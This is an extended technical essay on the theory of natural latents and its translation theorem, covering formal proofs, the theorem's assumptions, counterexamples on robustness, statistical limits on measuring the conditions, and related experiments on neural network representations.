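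People can also check a proof before they fully understand it. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal proof of a theorem because he had lingering doubts about the original argument. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, recounts that Johan Commelin's team verified the proof and also simplified it, without fully understanding it at the time. Lean makes such simplification safer because it shows immediately whether the rest of a proof still holds when part of it is replaced with something shorter. Terence Tao's group had formalized a theorem with a constant of 12 when a new paper lowered it to 11. They changed the number in the Lean statement, and about 90 per cent of the existing code still worked.

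The natural-latent proof has begun to change in the same way. Its constant has fallen from 1771 to 96, although a smaller constant doesn't necessarily mean a simpler argument. One reader spent about two weeks trying to get a proof from Fable before giving up, and now plans to wait until someone proves a small constant and then spend however long it takes to understand the proof.

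## The assumptions between the theorem and a real system

A machine-checked proof of the translation theorem would have the same conditions as the theorem. To apply the theorem with a person as Alice and an AI system as Bob, a researcher needs evidence that both assign the same probabilities to the same two observables. The system must have a latent that mediates between those observables, and the person's concept must be a natural latent over them. The errors in meeting these conditions must be small enough to leave a useful bound.

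### Agreement on observables

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* explains agreement in terms of bets. Whenever Alice and Bob find something directly observable to bet on, their odds are roughly the same. They need to agree only about the part of the world that contains X and Y, so the assumption allows an AI system to learn from data that no person has seen and to predict other things differently. A language model gives an explicit probability for every possible next piece of text, but people rarely have exact odds for anything, so a researcher would have to estimate them from what people say or do.

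The condition is most likely to fail where an AI system is most useful, since people want it to predict things they can't. One reader of the 2025 paper pointed out that if approximate agreement were enough, the theorem would apply to every domain where a superintelligent system predicts only a little better than people. Wentworth agreed, but added that the theorems don't always hold when this condition is only approximately met.

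*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth, 2024) shows why, using a channel that carries a million bits from input X to output Y. If the channel works, Y equals X. If it is broken, Y is random and independent of X. Alice thinks the channel works and assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ (about one in 10¹⁵) to it being broken, while Bob thinks it is broken and assigns the same probability to it working.

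- Alice can use a copy of X as her latent. It is an exact mediator, and X determines it. Y fails to determine it only if the channel is broken, so H(A|Y) is about 2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000, or 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits.
- Bob can use a constant. Each observable determines it, and its mediation error is the information that Bob expects X and Y to share, which is again about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits.
- The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models is about 50 bits in either direction, because each agent would need 50 bits of evidence to come round to the other's view.

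Both latents are natural to within a billionth of a bit, but one contains a million bits of information about the observables and the other contains none. A longer message can make this gap arbitrarily large, and a few more bits of divergence keep the errors tiny.

Fifty bits is little compared with a million, but Alice and Bob hardly agree in any ordinary sense, since she is almost certain that Y will equal X and he is almost certain that it won't. Some commenters therefore doubted that people and AI systems, or two systems with slightly different training data, would ever differ in this way. But small differences can add up to a divergence of 50 bits. Two models of a text that differ by 0.05 bits per word are 50 bits apart after 1,000 words.

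Suppose the channel in the example is in use only one time in 5,000, and both observables show whether it is in use. The divergence falls to 50/5,000, or 0.01 bits, which no longer looks like open disagreement, but the latents still differ by 200 bits on average. So even a very small divergence doesn't usefully limit how much the latents can differ.

The problem is much milder for small concepts. Suppose Alice has a yes-or-no concept, which she reads off X by one rule and off Y by another. Mediator Determines Redund, applied to Bob's own probabilities, bounds the uncertainty that Bob's latent leaves about Alice's reading of X. The bound is Bob's mediation error plus a term that depends on how often Bob expects the two readings to differ. If Alice expects them to differ 1 per cent of the time and Bob expects 2 per cent, that term is at most 0.14 bits under Bob's probabilities, compared with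 at most 0.08 under Alice's. The agents can disagree about much else, but the bound is useless if Bob thinks the two readings are unrelated, as in the channel example.

### Proposed repairs

Wentworth considered other measures of closeness but was reluctant to give up KL divergence, which fits well with the rest of information theory and with thermodynamics. Another option is to assume that the environment has a single true distribution and require both agents' latents to be natural under it.

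A third option is to choose the latents more carefully. If each agent redraws a latent from the observables, as in the resampling construction, the two latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits, on average, on what each value of the latent implies about X and Y. An addition to *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* extends this to any two distributions, with a bound that gets worse as the number of observables grows. A later theorem shows that if a latent stays natural when the weights of the mixture change, it is natural under each component. In the channel example, this requirement excludes both of the original latents, because a constant doesn't explain the dependence between X and Y when the channel works, and a copy of X can't be recovered from Y when the channel is broken.

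One commenter suggested that a realistic agent would keep a separate latent and a probability for each hypothesis. This works well here if the latent is the message when the channel works and the word "broken" when it doesn't. That latent mediates exactly in both models, and each observable leaves less than 10⁻¹³ bits of uncertainty about it. Alice and Bob could therefore share a latent with smaller errors than the ones they started with. But the definition of a natural latent doesn't require them to choose it, and a guarantee has to cover the choices they might make.

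Other readers questioned whether the instability is a fault. A short paper with one decisive experiment can lead neuroscientists to replace one theory of brain activity with another, and their concepts should then change a great deal. Alice and Bob could also settle their dispute by experiment, and one transmission is enough if the channel's condition persists.

New evidence can also break an approximate translation that used to work. Suppose a person and an AI system agree at first, and the system then collects data. If the system's latent determines the person's concept exactly, it still does so after any observation. But if the translation is wrong one time in 1,000, and the system observes something that happens one time in 1,000, the translation may be wrong in exactly the cases where that observation occurs. Wentworth expects updates of this kind to run into the same robustness problem.

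### The version with Solomonoff induction

Wentworth prefers to avoid the problem by replacing probabilities with the lengths of computer programs. Solomonoff induction is an idealised prediction method that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* describes a hypothetical customer and bartender who both predict this way and need to agree on what counts as a certain kind of drink.

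Each drink that the customer and the bartender can see is a string of bits. A string Λ satisfies mediation if Λ, together with one string of random detail for each drink, is close to the shortest description of all the drinks at once. A string Λ′ satisfies redundancy if, for every single drink, Λ′ plus some random detail is close to the shortest description of that drink alone. The theorem is that if Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy, a short program can compute Λ′ from Λ. If the customer and the bartender each find a string that meets both conditions, a short program can compute either string from the other.

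Different priors matter less in this version. Two agents may use different programming languages and so disagree about which programs are short. But a fixed program can translate one language into the other, so the disagreement adds at most about the translator's length to each error. An extra 1,000 bits of error matters little when the shared description is a million bits long, but it leaves no guarantee for a concept that takes 500 bits to describe.

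A reader objected that this does not really avoid the problem, because both agents still see the same data. The post assumes that the customer and the bartender observe the same drinks, and calls this "our most egregious simplification of the problem". An agent may also use information of its own, but the length of that information counts towards the errors. For a language model's training data, that length would far exceed the length of any concept's description. Wentworth has accepted that identical data is an unrealistic assumption.

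This version is also hard to test. No program can, in general, compute the length of the shortest description, so a researcher could only estimate the errors with compression software. A reviewer of the post regretted that it gave no rigorous example of such a latent. The reviewer proposed a construction that should work with high probability, but didn't prove that it does.

### The same two observables

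Alice and Bob must also divide their data into X and Y in the same way. Wentworth and Lorell call this assumption crucial and simply require that some shared division exists. They usually imagine X and Y as separate in space or time, though the proofs don't depend on that separation.

The choice can determine whether there is anything to translate. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review of the research by Chan, Lang and Jenner, gives the example of two particles that are always on the same side of a line's midpoint. To put numbers on it, suppose both particles are near +5 or both are near −5, each with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1. The side can be inferred from either position with an error rate below one in a million, and the positions are independent given the side, so the side is an almost perfect natural latent.

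We can also describe the same system by its centre of mass and the difference between the two positions. The side affects only the centre of mass. The sum and difference of two independent normal errors with the same spread are independent, so the new observables share no information, and only a trivial latent is natural over them. Physicists use both descriptions, and either can be computed from the other.

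Wentworth replied that the local structure of the universe strongly favours one way of dividing it up. He argued that it makes no sense to mix the states of distant patches of space into one variable, and that agents don't observe the world that way. Changing the description of a single patch does no harm, because relabelling X alone leaves mutual information unchanged. One reviewer was not convinced, objecting that it seems reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, and that a series of local changes to overlapping patches can add up to a change that involves the whole system.

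Locality helps less with a language model, because its input is text, while a person knows trees by sight and touch. The model and the person can share observables if both read the same document, with the first half as X and the second half as Y. But the halves then mostly share a topic, an author and a style, which may leave out much of what a person means by "tree".

### A mediator in the other agent

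*Why Care About Natural Latents?* illustrates the mediation condition with a neural network that predicts a series of numbers. Alice models the numbers as rolls of a biased die. An interpretability researcher, who studies the inner workings of networks, looks for activations (the values a network computes as it processes an input) that mediate between the first 100 numbers and the next 100. Any such activations must approximately encode the die's bias, though they may also encode other things.

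Wentworth and Lorell think anyone building a generative model would normally aim for mediation. They also allow Bob's latent to be any combination or function of his variables, and the observables need to be independent given that latent only under Bob's model. But training rewards good predictions, whether or not the network makes them through such a latent.

In some networks, mediation follows from the design. A recurrent network reads X one step at a time and keeps a hidden state, and its predictions about Y depend on X only through that state. The state is therefore an exact mediator under the network's own probabilities. A transformer, the design behind most language models, stores activations for every earlier word, which together are also an exact mediator. But these activations may amount to a copy of X. If X determines Alice's concept, a copy of X does too, and showing that the activations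 determine it would add little.

A researcher would learn more from a small set of activations that mediates, but such a set has to account for nearly everything that X and Y share. Suppose two passages of a document share 40 bits of information about topic, names, spelling and so on, and the chosen activations account for 38. The remaining 2 bits count in full towards the bound, which makes it useless for a yes-or-no concept, even if those bits have nothing to do with the concept.

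The researcher could replace the passages with Alice's yes-or-no readings of them, so that the activations only have to explain why the two readings agree. This makes the mediation condition much easier to meet but the theorem nearly redundant. If the readings always agree, the mediation error is exactly the uncertainty that the activations leave about the reading, which is what the theorem was supposed to bound. The researcher might as well test directly whether the activations predict Alice's concept. The theorem saves work only when the researcher has an independent reason, such as the network's design, to believe that mediation holds.

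### A natural latent for the concept

Alice's concept may not be a natural latent over any convenient observables. A reader of the 2025 paper remarked that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are in pain, and facial expression and heart rate each indicate pain correctly 80 per cent of the time. Each then leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether a patient is in pain. The two errors add up to 1.44 bits, more than the 1 bit of uncertainty before any measurement, so the theorem guarantees nothing. More measurements would help only if they were not all wrong about the same patients.

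Abstract concepts such as the number three, which a reader of the 2023 review asked about, raise a different difficulty. A rug, a sweater and a bottle on the floor are three objects, but nobody can learn that there are three from any one of them.

For a concept such as "dog", Wentworth and Lorell let each observable be a large set of randomly chosen dogs, perhaps 1,000 or 10,000. Either set gives a good estimate of the general statistical properties of dogs, and these properties are approximately a natural latent. This latent describes what dogs are like, and deciding whether a particular animal is a dog is a separate task. Filling both sets with grey, three-legged dogs would give a different latent, so a large collection of data has an enormous number of natural latents. Wentworth's main answer to which ones an AI system would learn is that some are natural over much larger parts of the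 world than others.

According to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, concepts such as trees, rolling and orangeness are probably more complicated than a single natural latent, and are built from several latents with different conditions. The bar example partly illustrates this. If the drinks fall into groups that each have their own natural latent and have nothing in common with each other, the customer and the bartender will find the same groups.

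Real beer and wine have something in common, since both are liquids that people drink from glasses. The researchers answer that each agent first takes its background knowledge into account, and only what remains needs the simple structure. This requires the agents to have the same background knowledge. The researchers guess that natural latents also organise this knowledge, which would let agents coordinate on it too. At present this is a second empirical conjecture in support of the first.

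An agent's goals may also affect how it categorizes things. The reviewer who asked for an example argued that real categories are partly "value-laden", because some features matter more to an agent's decisions than others. A forager and a botanist may divide up the same plants differently, although each could predict what the other will see. The theorem's conditions involve only probabilities, so they don't account for such differences.

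### Errors small enough to be useful

A researcher who wants to guess a yes-or-no concept correctly at least 95 per cent of the time needs a bound of about 0.1 bits. The mediation error and the two redundancy errors must add up to no more than that. If the mediation error is 0.02 bits, each redundancy error can be at most 0.04 bits, which corresponds to a wrong reading about once in 230 cases. Starting from a stochastic natural latent is harder, because the best proved value of C could multiply its error by 96.

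Errors must be much smaller for rare concepts. A concept present in one case in 1,000 carries only 0.011 bits of information, so an error of 0.1 bits is about nine times its entire content. A system that always says the concept is absent is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Many concepts that matter for safety, such as an attempt at sabotage, are rare in ordinary data, so a bound that is good on average may guarantee nothing about them.

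### From a latent to a place in the network

If all of these conditions hold, the theorem guarantees that some function takes Bob's latent to Alice's, but it does not help researchers find the latent among a network's weights and activations. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* assumes that an interpretability researcher has already found the right activations.

Even defining the probabilities takes care. An ordinary network computes the same activations every time for a given input, so any randomness comes from the choice of inputs. With unlimited precision, a single activation could encode an entire photograph, so to get meaningful errors in bits, a researcher has to decide how far to round the activations or how much noise to add.

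The function may also be impossible to compute in practice. Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrate this with a one-way permutation, which scrambles a string easily but is, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to undo. If Bob's latent is the scrambled form of Alice's, each determines the other and every condition in bits holds perfectly. But if the string is random and 256 bits long, recovering Alice's latent by trial and error could take about 10⁷⁷ attempts. The version with program lengths doesn't solve this problem, because a program that tries every possible string is very short and its running time doesn't count.

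A network's activations could plausibly contain the information about a concept in a form that only a long calculation can extract, though nobody expects training to go as far as encrypting it. Chan, Lang and Jenner point to work on information theory with limits on computation, which might allow a theorem about functions that a small network or a fast program can compute.

Finding the concept is also only part of alignment. To pursue what people value, an AI system would have to use the concept in its own goals. It could accurately represent what people mean by "tree" but treat this only as a fact about people.

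When a reader of the 2025 paper asked about applications to AI safety, Wentworth replied that anyone who tries to apply the results directly to language models is "probably very deeply confused about natural abstractions", and about language and intelligence too. The plan was to develop a general theory of agency first and then connect it to practice. Wentworth gave no detailed reasons in the reply, but the difficulties of choosing observables in text and finding a small mediator would be good ones.

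Some readers are frustrated that the theory remains at the level of random variables and diagrams. One contrasted it with experiments that had found internal directions for concepts such as truthfulness in real language models, and wanted to see the theory used to identify the abstractions in an actual model, even an old one such as GPT-2.

### The 2023 review and what came after it

Chan, Lang and Jenner had already made the general complaint that the theorems fall well short of the natural abstraction hypothesis. They split the hypothesis into two parts, one that many minds learn similar abstractions and the other that a particular piece of mathematics, based on redundant information, describes those abstractions well. They found that intuition and examples substantially supported many of the hypothesis's claims, but warned against counting the theorems as significant evidence for most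 of them.

| Complaint in the review | Later work | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Key theorems describe infinite limits | Bounds that allow finite errors | Evidence that real errors are small enough |
| Several claims have only proof sketches | Full hand proofs, and Lean proofs of some results | A public Lean proof of the translation theorem |
| Results depend on the choice of variables | An explicit assumption that agents share the choice | A method for finding the right variables |
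| Results ignore how a mind encodes an abstraction | A version based on program length | A limit on the time that translation takes |
| Nothing shows that abstractions are discrete | A unique grouping, if groups share nothing | Evidence that real categories fit |
| Nothing shows that summaries are low-dimensional | None among the results above | A theorem or measurements |
| Nothing shows that minds converge | Guarantees for latents that meet the conditions | Evidence that training produces such latents |

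The clearest progress is on finite errors. The reviewers gave the example of a rotating gear, whose speed matters to someone a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy, so a theorem about infinite distance doesn't cover it. Wentworth agreed, and later admitted that the finite case had been harder than expected. By the end of 2023, Wentworth and Lorell had a framework that handled approximation, which they described as "a major piece missing previously". The translation theorem comes from this later framework.

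Wentworth also accepted the complaint about encoding and most of the complaint about missing support. An earlier post had called it "basically proven" that most physical systems have low-dimensional summaries of what matters far away. The reviewers pointed out that the proofs didn't address dimension, and Wentworth conceded having been "a bit overexcited".

The most important gap is still convergence. A selection theorem could fill it by showing that a certain kind of training or evolution produces minds that use natural latents. The reviewers knew of no such theorem, and Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 reasons for expecting convergence were still intuitive. Another researcher who reviewed the critique added that such a theorem would have to draw on learning theory, because real minds can't use an abstraction that takes too much data or computation to learn.

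### Turning the premises into theorems

A formal statement could include each premise. For example, a Lean theorem could replace exact agreement with the assumption that Bob expects Alice's two readings to differ at most 2 per cent of the time, and derive the corresponding bound. This would be worthwhile because the new assumption is easier to test than agreement about every detail of two photographs, but someone would still have to measure the rate.

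A formal account of locality could replace the assumption of shared observables. It would define patches of space, describe how signals travel between them, and include a proof that every admissible division gives the same latents up to a small error. A researcher would then have to show that the account fits both a person's senses and the system's inputs. Similarly, a theorem about efficient translation could assume that a network of a certain size can compute the function from Bob's latent to Alice's. Trying to train such a network would be a natural test of whether one exists.

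A selection theorem would help most, because it could derive both mediation and the existence of a suitable latent from facts about training. It might assume that the network must pass information through a narrow channel, that some of its inputs are unreliable, and that training finds a solution close to the best one. Engineers can determine a channel's width from the network's design, but it is much harder to show that training a large network came close to the best solution. They could apply the theorem only to networks for which somebody had shown this.

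Mediation in a recurrent network is probably the easiest premise to prove. Given a formal description of the network, Lean could check that the hidden state mediates for every setting of the weights. Someone would still need to confirm that the running program matches the description and that information about X can't reach the predictions of Y by another route, such as an external memory. They would also need to compare those predictions with a person's.

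## Measuring the conditions in data and trained models

To test a bridging claim directly, a researcher has to estimate the errors for a particular concept. Suppose the concept is "night" and the data are photographs of streets, with the left half of each as X and the right half as Y. The candidate latent L could be a day-or-night label based on the camera's clock. The guarantee is useful only if the redundancy errors H(L|X) and H(L|Y) and the mediation error I(X;Y|L) add up to at most about 0.1 bits.

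The redundancy errors are the easy part to measure. The researcher trains a program to predict the label from the left half alone, then averages −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct label over photographs it has never seen. This average is the cross-entropy, and apart from sampling error it can't be lower than H(L|X), however good or bad the program is. A program that is always 99 per cent sure of its answer, and is right 99 per cent of the time, scores 0.08 bits, so H(L|X) is at most about 0.08 bits. This bound requires no assumptions about what photographs are like.

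Mediation is much harder to measure than redundancy. The error is H(Y|L) − H(Y|X,L), where the second term is the uncertainty about the right half that would remain for the best possible predictor, given the left half and the label. If seeing the left half doesn't improve the researcher's predictor, the left half may add no information beyond the label, or the predictor may be poor. So a good mediation score, unlike a good redundancy score, is not a guarantee, because a better predictor might still reveal an error.

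Even a simple program would find that the label in this example is not a mediator, because the left half of a photograph also shows the weather, the style of the buildings and the quality of the camera, all of which help to predict the right half. A mediator would have to include this information, so the researcher needs a way to look for better candidates than a single label.

### Looking for candidates

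The three-variable test from *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* needs no label. It checks whether each of the observed variables X, Y and Z mediates between the other two. If so, Z can serve as a latent over X and Y, because the mediation errors I(X;Y|Z), I(Z;X|Y) and I(Z;Y|X) are also the three errors of a stochastic natural latent. The analyst would then compute the deterministic latent that the three variables share.

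Three unrelated variables also pass, so the analyst has to check that the variables have something in common. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example, temperature, shows a less obvious difficulty. Suppose three thermometers measure the same normally distributed temperature with independent errors.

| Size of a thermometer's error, relative to the spread of temperatures | Bits that two thermometers share | Error on each of the three conditions, in bits |
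|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.085 |
| 0.1 | 2.83 | 0.205 |
| 0.01 | 6.14 | 0.208 |

Better thermometers share more information, but the errors level off at about 0.21 bits each, because a mistake in the third reading shifts it relative to both of the others. The three errors then add up to 0.62 bits. With C = 96, Lorell's theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 60 bits. A constant has a total error equal to the information shared, so the guarantee improves on a constant only if the thermometers share more than 60 bits, which no real instrument could achieve.

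The test suits concepts with few values better, although in that case the analyst may not need Lorell's theorem. Suppose three people label photographs as day or night, the two are equally common, and each person is independently wrong 1 per cent of the time. The three errors are 0.041 bits each, or 0.12 in total, and the theorem then gives a bound of 11.7 bits. The analyst can instead take one person's labels as the latent and measure its deterministic errors directly. These total 0.32 bits, which is far better than 11.7 but still too large to be much use.

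Wentworth and Lorell have also described a way to calculate a latent from three or more observables. For each observable, the analyst draws a new value from its distribution given all the others, and the new values together form the latent. Redrawing keeps what an observable shares with the others and replaces the rest with fresh noise. Redundancy here means that any one observable is enough to determine the latent. If some latent has a mediation error of m and a redundancy error of r, then the new latent's redundancy error is at most 9m + 7r, and its mediation error is no larger than its redundancy error.

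A bad result from this method therefore rules out every good latent. Wentworth and Lorell tried it on 24 simulated measurements of one quantity, with noise half as large as the quantity's spread. The redundancy error was 2.13 bits, close to the 2.14 bits for the true quantity, because one noisy measurement gives much less information than 24. No latent for that system can have 9m + 7r below 2.13 bits.

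The simulation used normal distributions, whose conditional distributions can all be calculated with a formula. With real photographs, an analyst would need an image model to fill in each missing patch from the rest, and the calculated latent would partly reflect the model's mistakes.

*Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* offers a simpler target for a computer search. For a latent that is a function of two observables, the total deterministic error is

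I(X;Y) + 3H(L) − 2[I(X;L) + I(Y;L)].

At any fixed entropy H(L), the best latent is therefore the one with the largest sum of mutual informations. The label in the block example has entropy 1 bit and shares 1 bit with each observable, so its total is 1 + 3 − 4 = 0. A copy of X has entropy 2 bits and shares 2 bits with X and 1 bit with Y, so its total is 1 + 6 − 6 = 1. Raising the entropy of the best latent tends to reduce the mediation error and increase the redundancy errors, so an analyst could try a range of entropies and keep the latent with the lowest total.

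### What samples can't show

All of these methods need estimates of conditional independence or mutual information. In 2020, Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved a limit on tests of whether X and Y are independent given L, when all three are continuous. A valid test raises a false alarm at most 5 per cent of the time whenever X and Y are independent given L. They showed that when X and Y are dependent given L, any such test detects this at most 5 per cent of the time too, whatever the distribution and however many samples it uses.

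The reason is that a continuous variable can hold information that a test cannot detect. If a latent fails to mediate between X and Y, we can keep its first ten decimal places and use the later ones to encode the value of X. The new latent determines X, so X and Y are independent given it, and a valid test must usually pass it. But no test can check every decimal place for every possible code, so the test cannot distinguish samples of the new latent from samples of the old one, and must usually pass the old one too. A pass from a test that is valid for all continuous distributions is therefore no evidence of mediation.

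David McAllester and Karl Stratos proved a related limit on estimating mutual information from N samples. If a method gives a lower bound that is correct with high confidence for every distribution, that bound cannot be larger than roughly a constant times log N.

For example, suppose X and Y each take 2¹⁰⁰ values, all equally likely. They may be independent, or a fixed but unknown scrambling may turn each value of X into a value of Y, so that they share 100 bits. A million samples will almost certainly contain no repeated value in either case, and without a repeat we can't tell the two cases apart from the data. Repeats become likely only when the number of samples approaches the square root of the number of values. A million samples are therefore enough to confirm about 40 bits of shared information, while confirming 100 bits would take about 10¹⁵ samples.

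The same example rules out a general upper bound on the mediation error, because samples that look independent could always have come from the scrambled world. This matters little for a day-or-night label, which carries at most 1 bit, but a great deal for two halves of a photograph, which may share hundreds of bits.

Researchers ran into similar trouble when they tried to measure how much information each layer of a neural network keeps about its input. According to *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026), the true value can be infinite for continuous inputs, and for a finite dataset it can be the same at every layer. For example, if every layer gives each of 50,000 training images its own pattern of activations, then every layer has log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits of information about which image was the input. Sorting the activations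 into bins gives more varied numbers, but the variation can reflect how tightly the activations cluster even when no information is lost.

The results have also depended on the method and the task. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that a 2018 experiment on handwritten digits found no loss of information during training in networks with ReLU units, a common type. A 2019 experiment did find a loss in ReLU networks, on tasks that included irrelevant information. In 2020, researchers applied another estimator to image networks, but it did not scale to standard designs such as VGG and ResNet. A measurement of natural latents in a large network would face the same problems and would also need conditional mutual information, which is harder to estimate.

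### Assumptions that make a test possible

Both theorems concern methods that have to work for every distribution. A researcher who can rule out some distributions in advance has several options.

If X, Y and L have only a few values each, the researcher can count how often each combination occurs. Counting tends to overstate the mediation error, because chance fluctuations look like dependence. If mediation holds exactly, the average overstatement with N samples is about

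(|X| − 1)(|Y| − 1)|L| / (2N ln 2) bits,

where |X| is the number of values that X can take. With two values each and 1,000 photographs, that is only 0.0014 bits. If the researcher sorts each half of the photograph into 100 categories and uses a latent with 10 values, they need about 7 million photographs to bring it down to 0.01 bits. Coarser categories need less data, but then the result applies only to the categories. The details within them may still be dependent.

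If the averages of X and Y vary smoothly with L, regression can help test whether X and Y are independent given L. Shah and Peters proposed predicting X from L and Y from L, then testing whether the prediction errors are correlated. Their test is valid if the predictions improve quickly enough as the sample grows. It can miss dependence that doesn't show up as a correlation, for instance when X affects how widely Y varies but not its average.

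When relationships are linear, a researcher can test for a latent even if nobody has recorded it. Suppose four measurements depend linearly on one hidden cause and are otherwise independent, and their correlations with the cause are a, b, c and d. The correlation between the first two measurements is then ab, the correlation between the last two is cd, and their product is abcd. Any other way of pairing up the four gives the same product, which the researcher can check from the measurements alone. *Learning the Structure of Linear Latent Variable Models* (Silva, Scheines and colleagues, 2006) describes search procedures that find groups of recorded variables that become independent given a single unrecorded cause. These procedures search for mediators and don't require any one measurement to determine the cause, so a natural latent would also have to pass a redundancy test.

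A language model offers another option, because it gives an explicit probability for any continuation Y of a text X. Let L be a small set of activations, suitably rounded, that the model computes from X. The researcher trains a second predictor, q, that sees only L. Then they sample continuations from the model and average

log₂ P(Y|X) − log₂ q(Y|L).

Apart from sampling error, this average is at least as large as the model's own mediation error I(X;Y|L), so it gives the upper bound that the translation theorem needs. This avoids the earlier difficulty because the model supplies the probabilities that a researcher would otherwise have to estimate. But the bound is useful only if q is almost as good as the full model. For the bound to be below 0.02 bits on a 100-word continuation, q must lose less than 0.0002 bits per word on average.

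### What anyone has measured so far

No published study appears to have estimated all three errors for a concept in a real dataset or a trained network. The numerical work on natural latents has used simulated systems, such as the noisy measurements above and the small made-up distributions in the search for counterexamples.

In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months trying to apply the theory to a real network. They worked on an image editor that would let users change natural latents inside an image-generating network, for instance to move one person's head. It did not work very well, and they later considered the project a major mistake because it taught them very little. The failure isn't strong evidence against the theory, because they had deliberately used the quickest method at every step. An earlier experiment with a small network trained on handwritten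 digits had worked about as well, but its aim was only to move anything in the picture in any natural way.

Wentworth prefers image models to language models for this work because he thinks patterns in pixels are easier to connect to patterns in the physical world than patterns in text are. Other researchers disagreed, and one argued that text is far cleaner than a grid of pixels and corresponds more directly to the concepts people use.

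By the end of 2025 the pair's main focus had moved on from natural latents. *The Plan* (2025) calls the question of how networks represent the structure of their environment "much more wide open" than the question of what structure physical systems have. It suggests training networks with different designs on images or video, working out how each represents the same physical systems, and looking for what the representations have in common. Adragna, a fellow at Dovetail, has asked whether existing language models learn natural latents. The evidence so far is indirect and comes mostly from researchers who were studying something else.

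### Networks that resemble one another

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data are converging on the same statistical model of reality. For one of their measures, they gave two networks the same items, listed the ones each network represented as most similar to a given item, and counted how many appeared on both lists. More capable language models agreed better with vision models, but the highest score was about 0.16 out of 1.

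One critic questions what this agreement means, because today's networks learn from photographs, text and code that people chose to record, with instruments people designed. The networks may therefore be converging on a human record of the world. Combining more datasets would broaden the record, but people would still have made all of it. Agreement on simple features is also weak evidence of agreement on concepts. Chris Olah and colleagues reported in 2020 that several image networks contain similar detectors for edges and curves, but these detectors are close to the best possible way to summarise a small patch of any image. There is much less evidence that networks converge on the same detector for dogs or trees.

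Even perfect similarity between representations would establish neither mediation nor redundancy. If two networks both store a copy of X from the block example, their representations are identical, but a copy of X has a redundancy error of 1 bit. If both networks instead store the block label exactly, along with many private details that differ between them, their representations may have few neighbours in common, although anyone could read the same natural latent from either. Similarity scores bear on whether different minds converge, but testing the two conditions would require dividing each input into X and Y and measuring what each part reveals.

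### A transformer trained on five hidden processes

Controlled experiments avoid some of the uncertainty because the researchers create the hidden variables themselves. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on sequences produced by five hidden processes running in parallel. At each step, every process emits a symbol, and the five symbols together form one of 432 possible tokens. The training data does not indicate that a token has parts.

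An ideal observer predicts the next token by tracking the probability of each hidden state. It can do this for all five processes jointly, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or separately, which takes 5 × 2 = 10. If the processes stay independent once the tokens are known, tracking them separately loses no information.

At the start of training, the network's activations needed about 100 dimensions to account for 95 per cent of their variance. By the end they needed 11, while a joint representation would have needed 135. Networks with 480 dimensions gave similar results, which suggests that the main network's representation was not compact merely because it had only 120 dimensions available. A linear formula could recover the ideal observer's probabilities for each process from the activations, and the network represented different processes in nearly perpendicular directions.

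The experiment bears on mediation. If X is the past and Y is the future, the ideal observer's probabilities contain everything the past reveals about the future, so they are an exact mediator. The trained network contains a compact approximation to this mediator, which is encouraging for the translation theorem. But Shai and colleagues measured dimensions and regression errors, and the remaining 5 per cent of the variance could still carry information about the future. To rule that out, they would need to estimate that information in bits.

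The experiment doesn't test redundancy, and these probabilities probably wouldn't satisfy it. One past might make an ideal observer 60 per cent sure of a hidden state and another past 70 per cent sure. The same future could follow either past, so it wouldn't determine which probability the observer had. Mediation also requires the observables to be independent given the latent, whereas in the experiment the hidden processes are independent given the tokens.

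In a second, less encouraging experiment, the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones. This makes the probabilities for the five processes depend on each other, so tracking them separately loses information. With 20 per cent of tokens replaced, the network still settled close to the compact representation. With more noise, it reached the compact representation within a few hundred training steps and later expanded it, which improved its predictions. Training therefore seems to be biased towards a compact latent even when that latent isn't an exact mediator. The translation theorem still applies in this case, but the lost information counts as mediation error and weakens the bound.

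### Swapping activations

Interpretability researchers more often test whether a network uses a variable than whether the variable is natural. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on one input, replace some of its activations with those from another input, and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) show in *Bucketing the Good Apples* how an average score can mislead. They trained a small language model on a logic task whose answer is true if A and B are both true, or if C is true. One set of activations seemed to represent the answer, and predictions based on this were correct for about 78 per cent of swaps. When the researchers grouped the inputs by which swaps worked, they found that the activations behaved like the answer mainly when A and B were not both true. In those cases the answer is just C, so a variable that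 tracked only C would also seem to represent the answer.

Interventions show whether a network uses a variable. The conditions for natural latents, mediation and redundancy, don't cover that, and interventions don't test them. The warning about averages also applies to natural latents, because each error is an average over all inputs. A variable that tracked only C would match the answer on seven inputs in eight, but every mismatch would fall in the quarter of inputs where A and B are both true. Researchers who measure the errors should also report them separately for the kinds of input that matter.

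### LeJEPA, where theorem and experiment meet

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, May 2026) combines theorems checked in Lean with experiments on their assumptions. LeJEPA trains a network without labels by giving it two views of the same thing, such as two nearby frames of a video, and training it to represent them similarly. The training objective also keeps the representations spread out in a normal distribution, so that the network can't represent everything by the same point.

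The main theorem assumes that an unknown process generates the data from independent, normally distributed hidden variables, and that each variable has a correlation of ρ between the two views. Given these assumptions, the best possible representation under LeJEPA's objective is the true hidden variables, up to a rotation or reflection.

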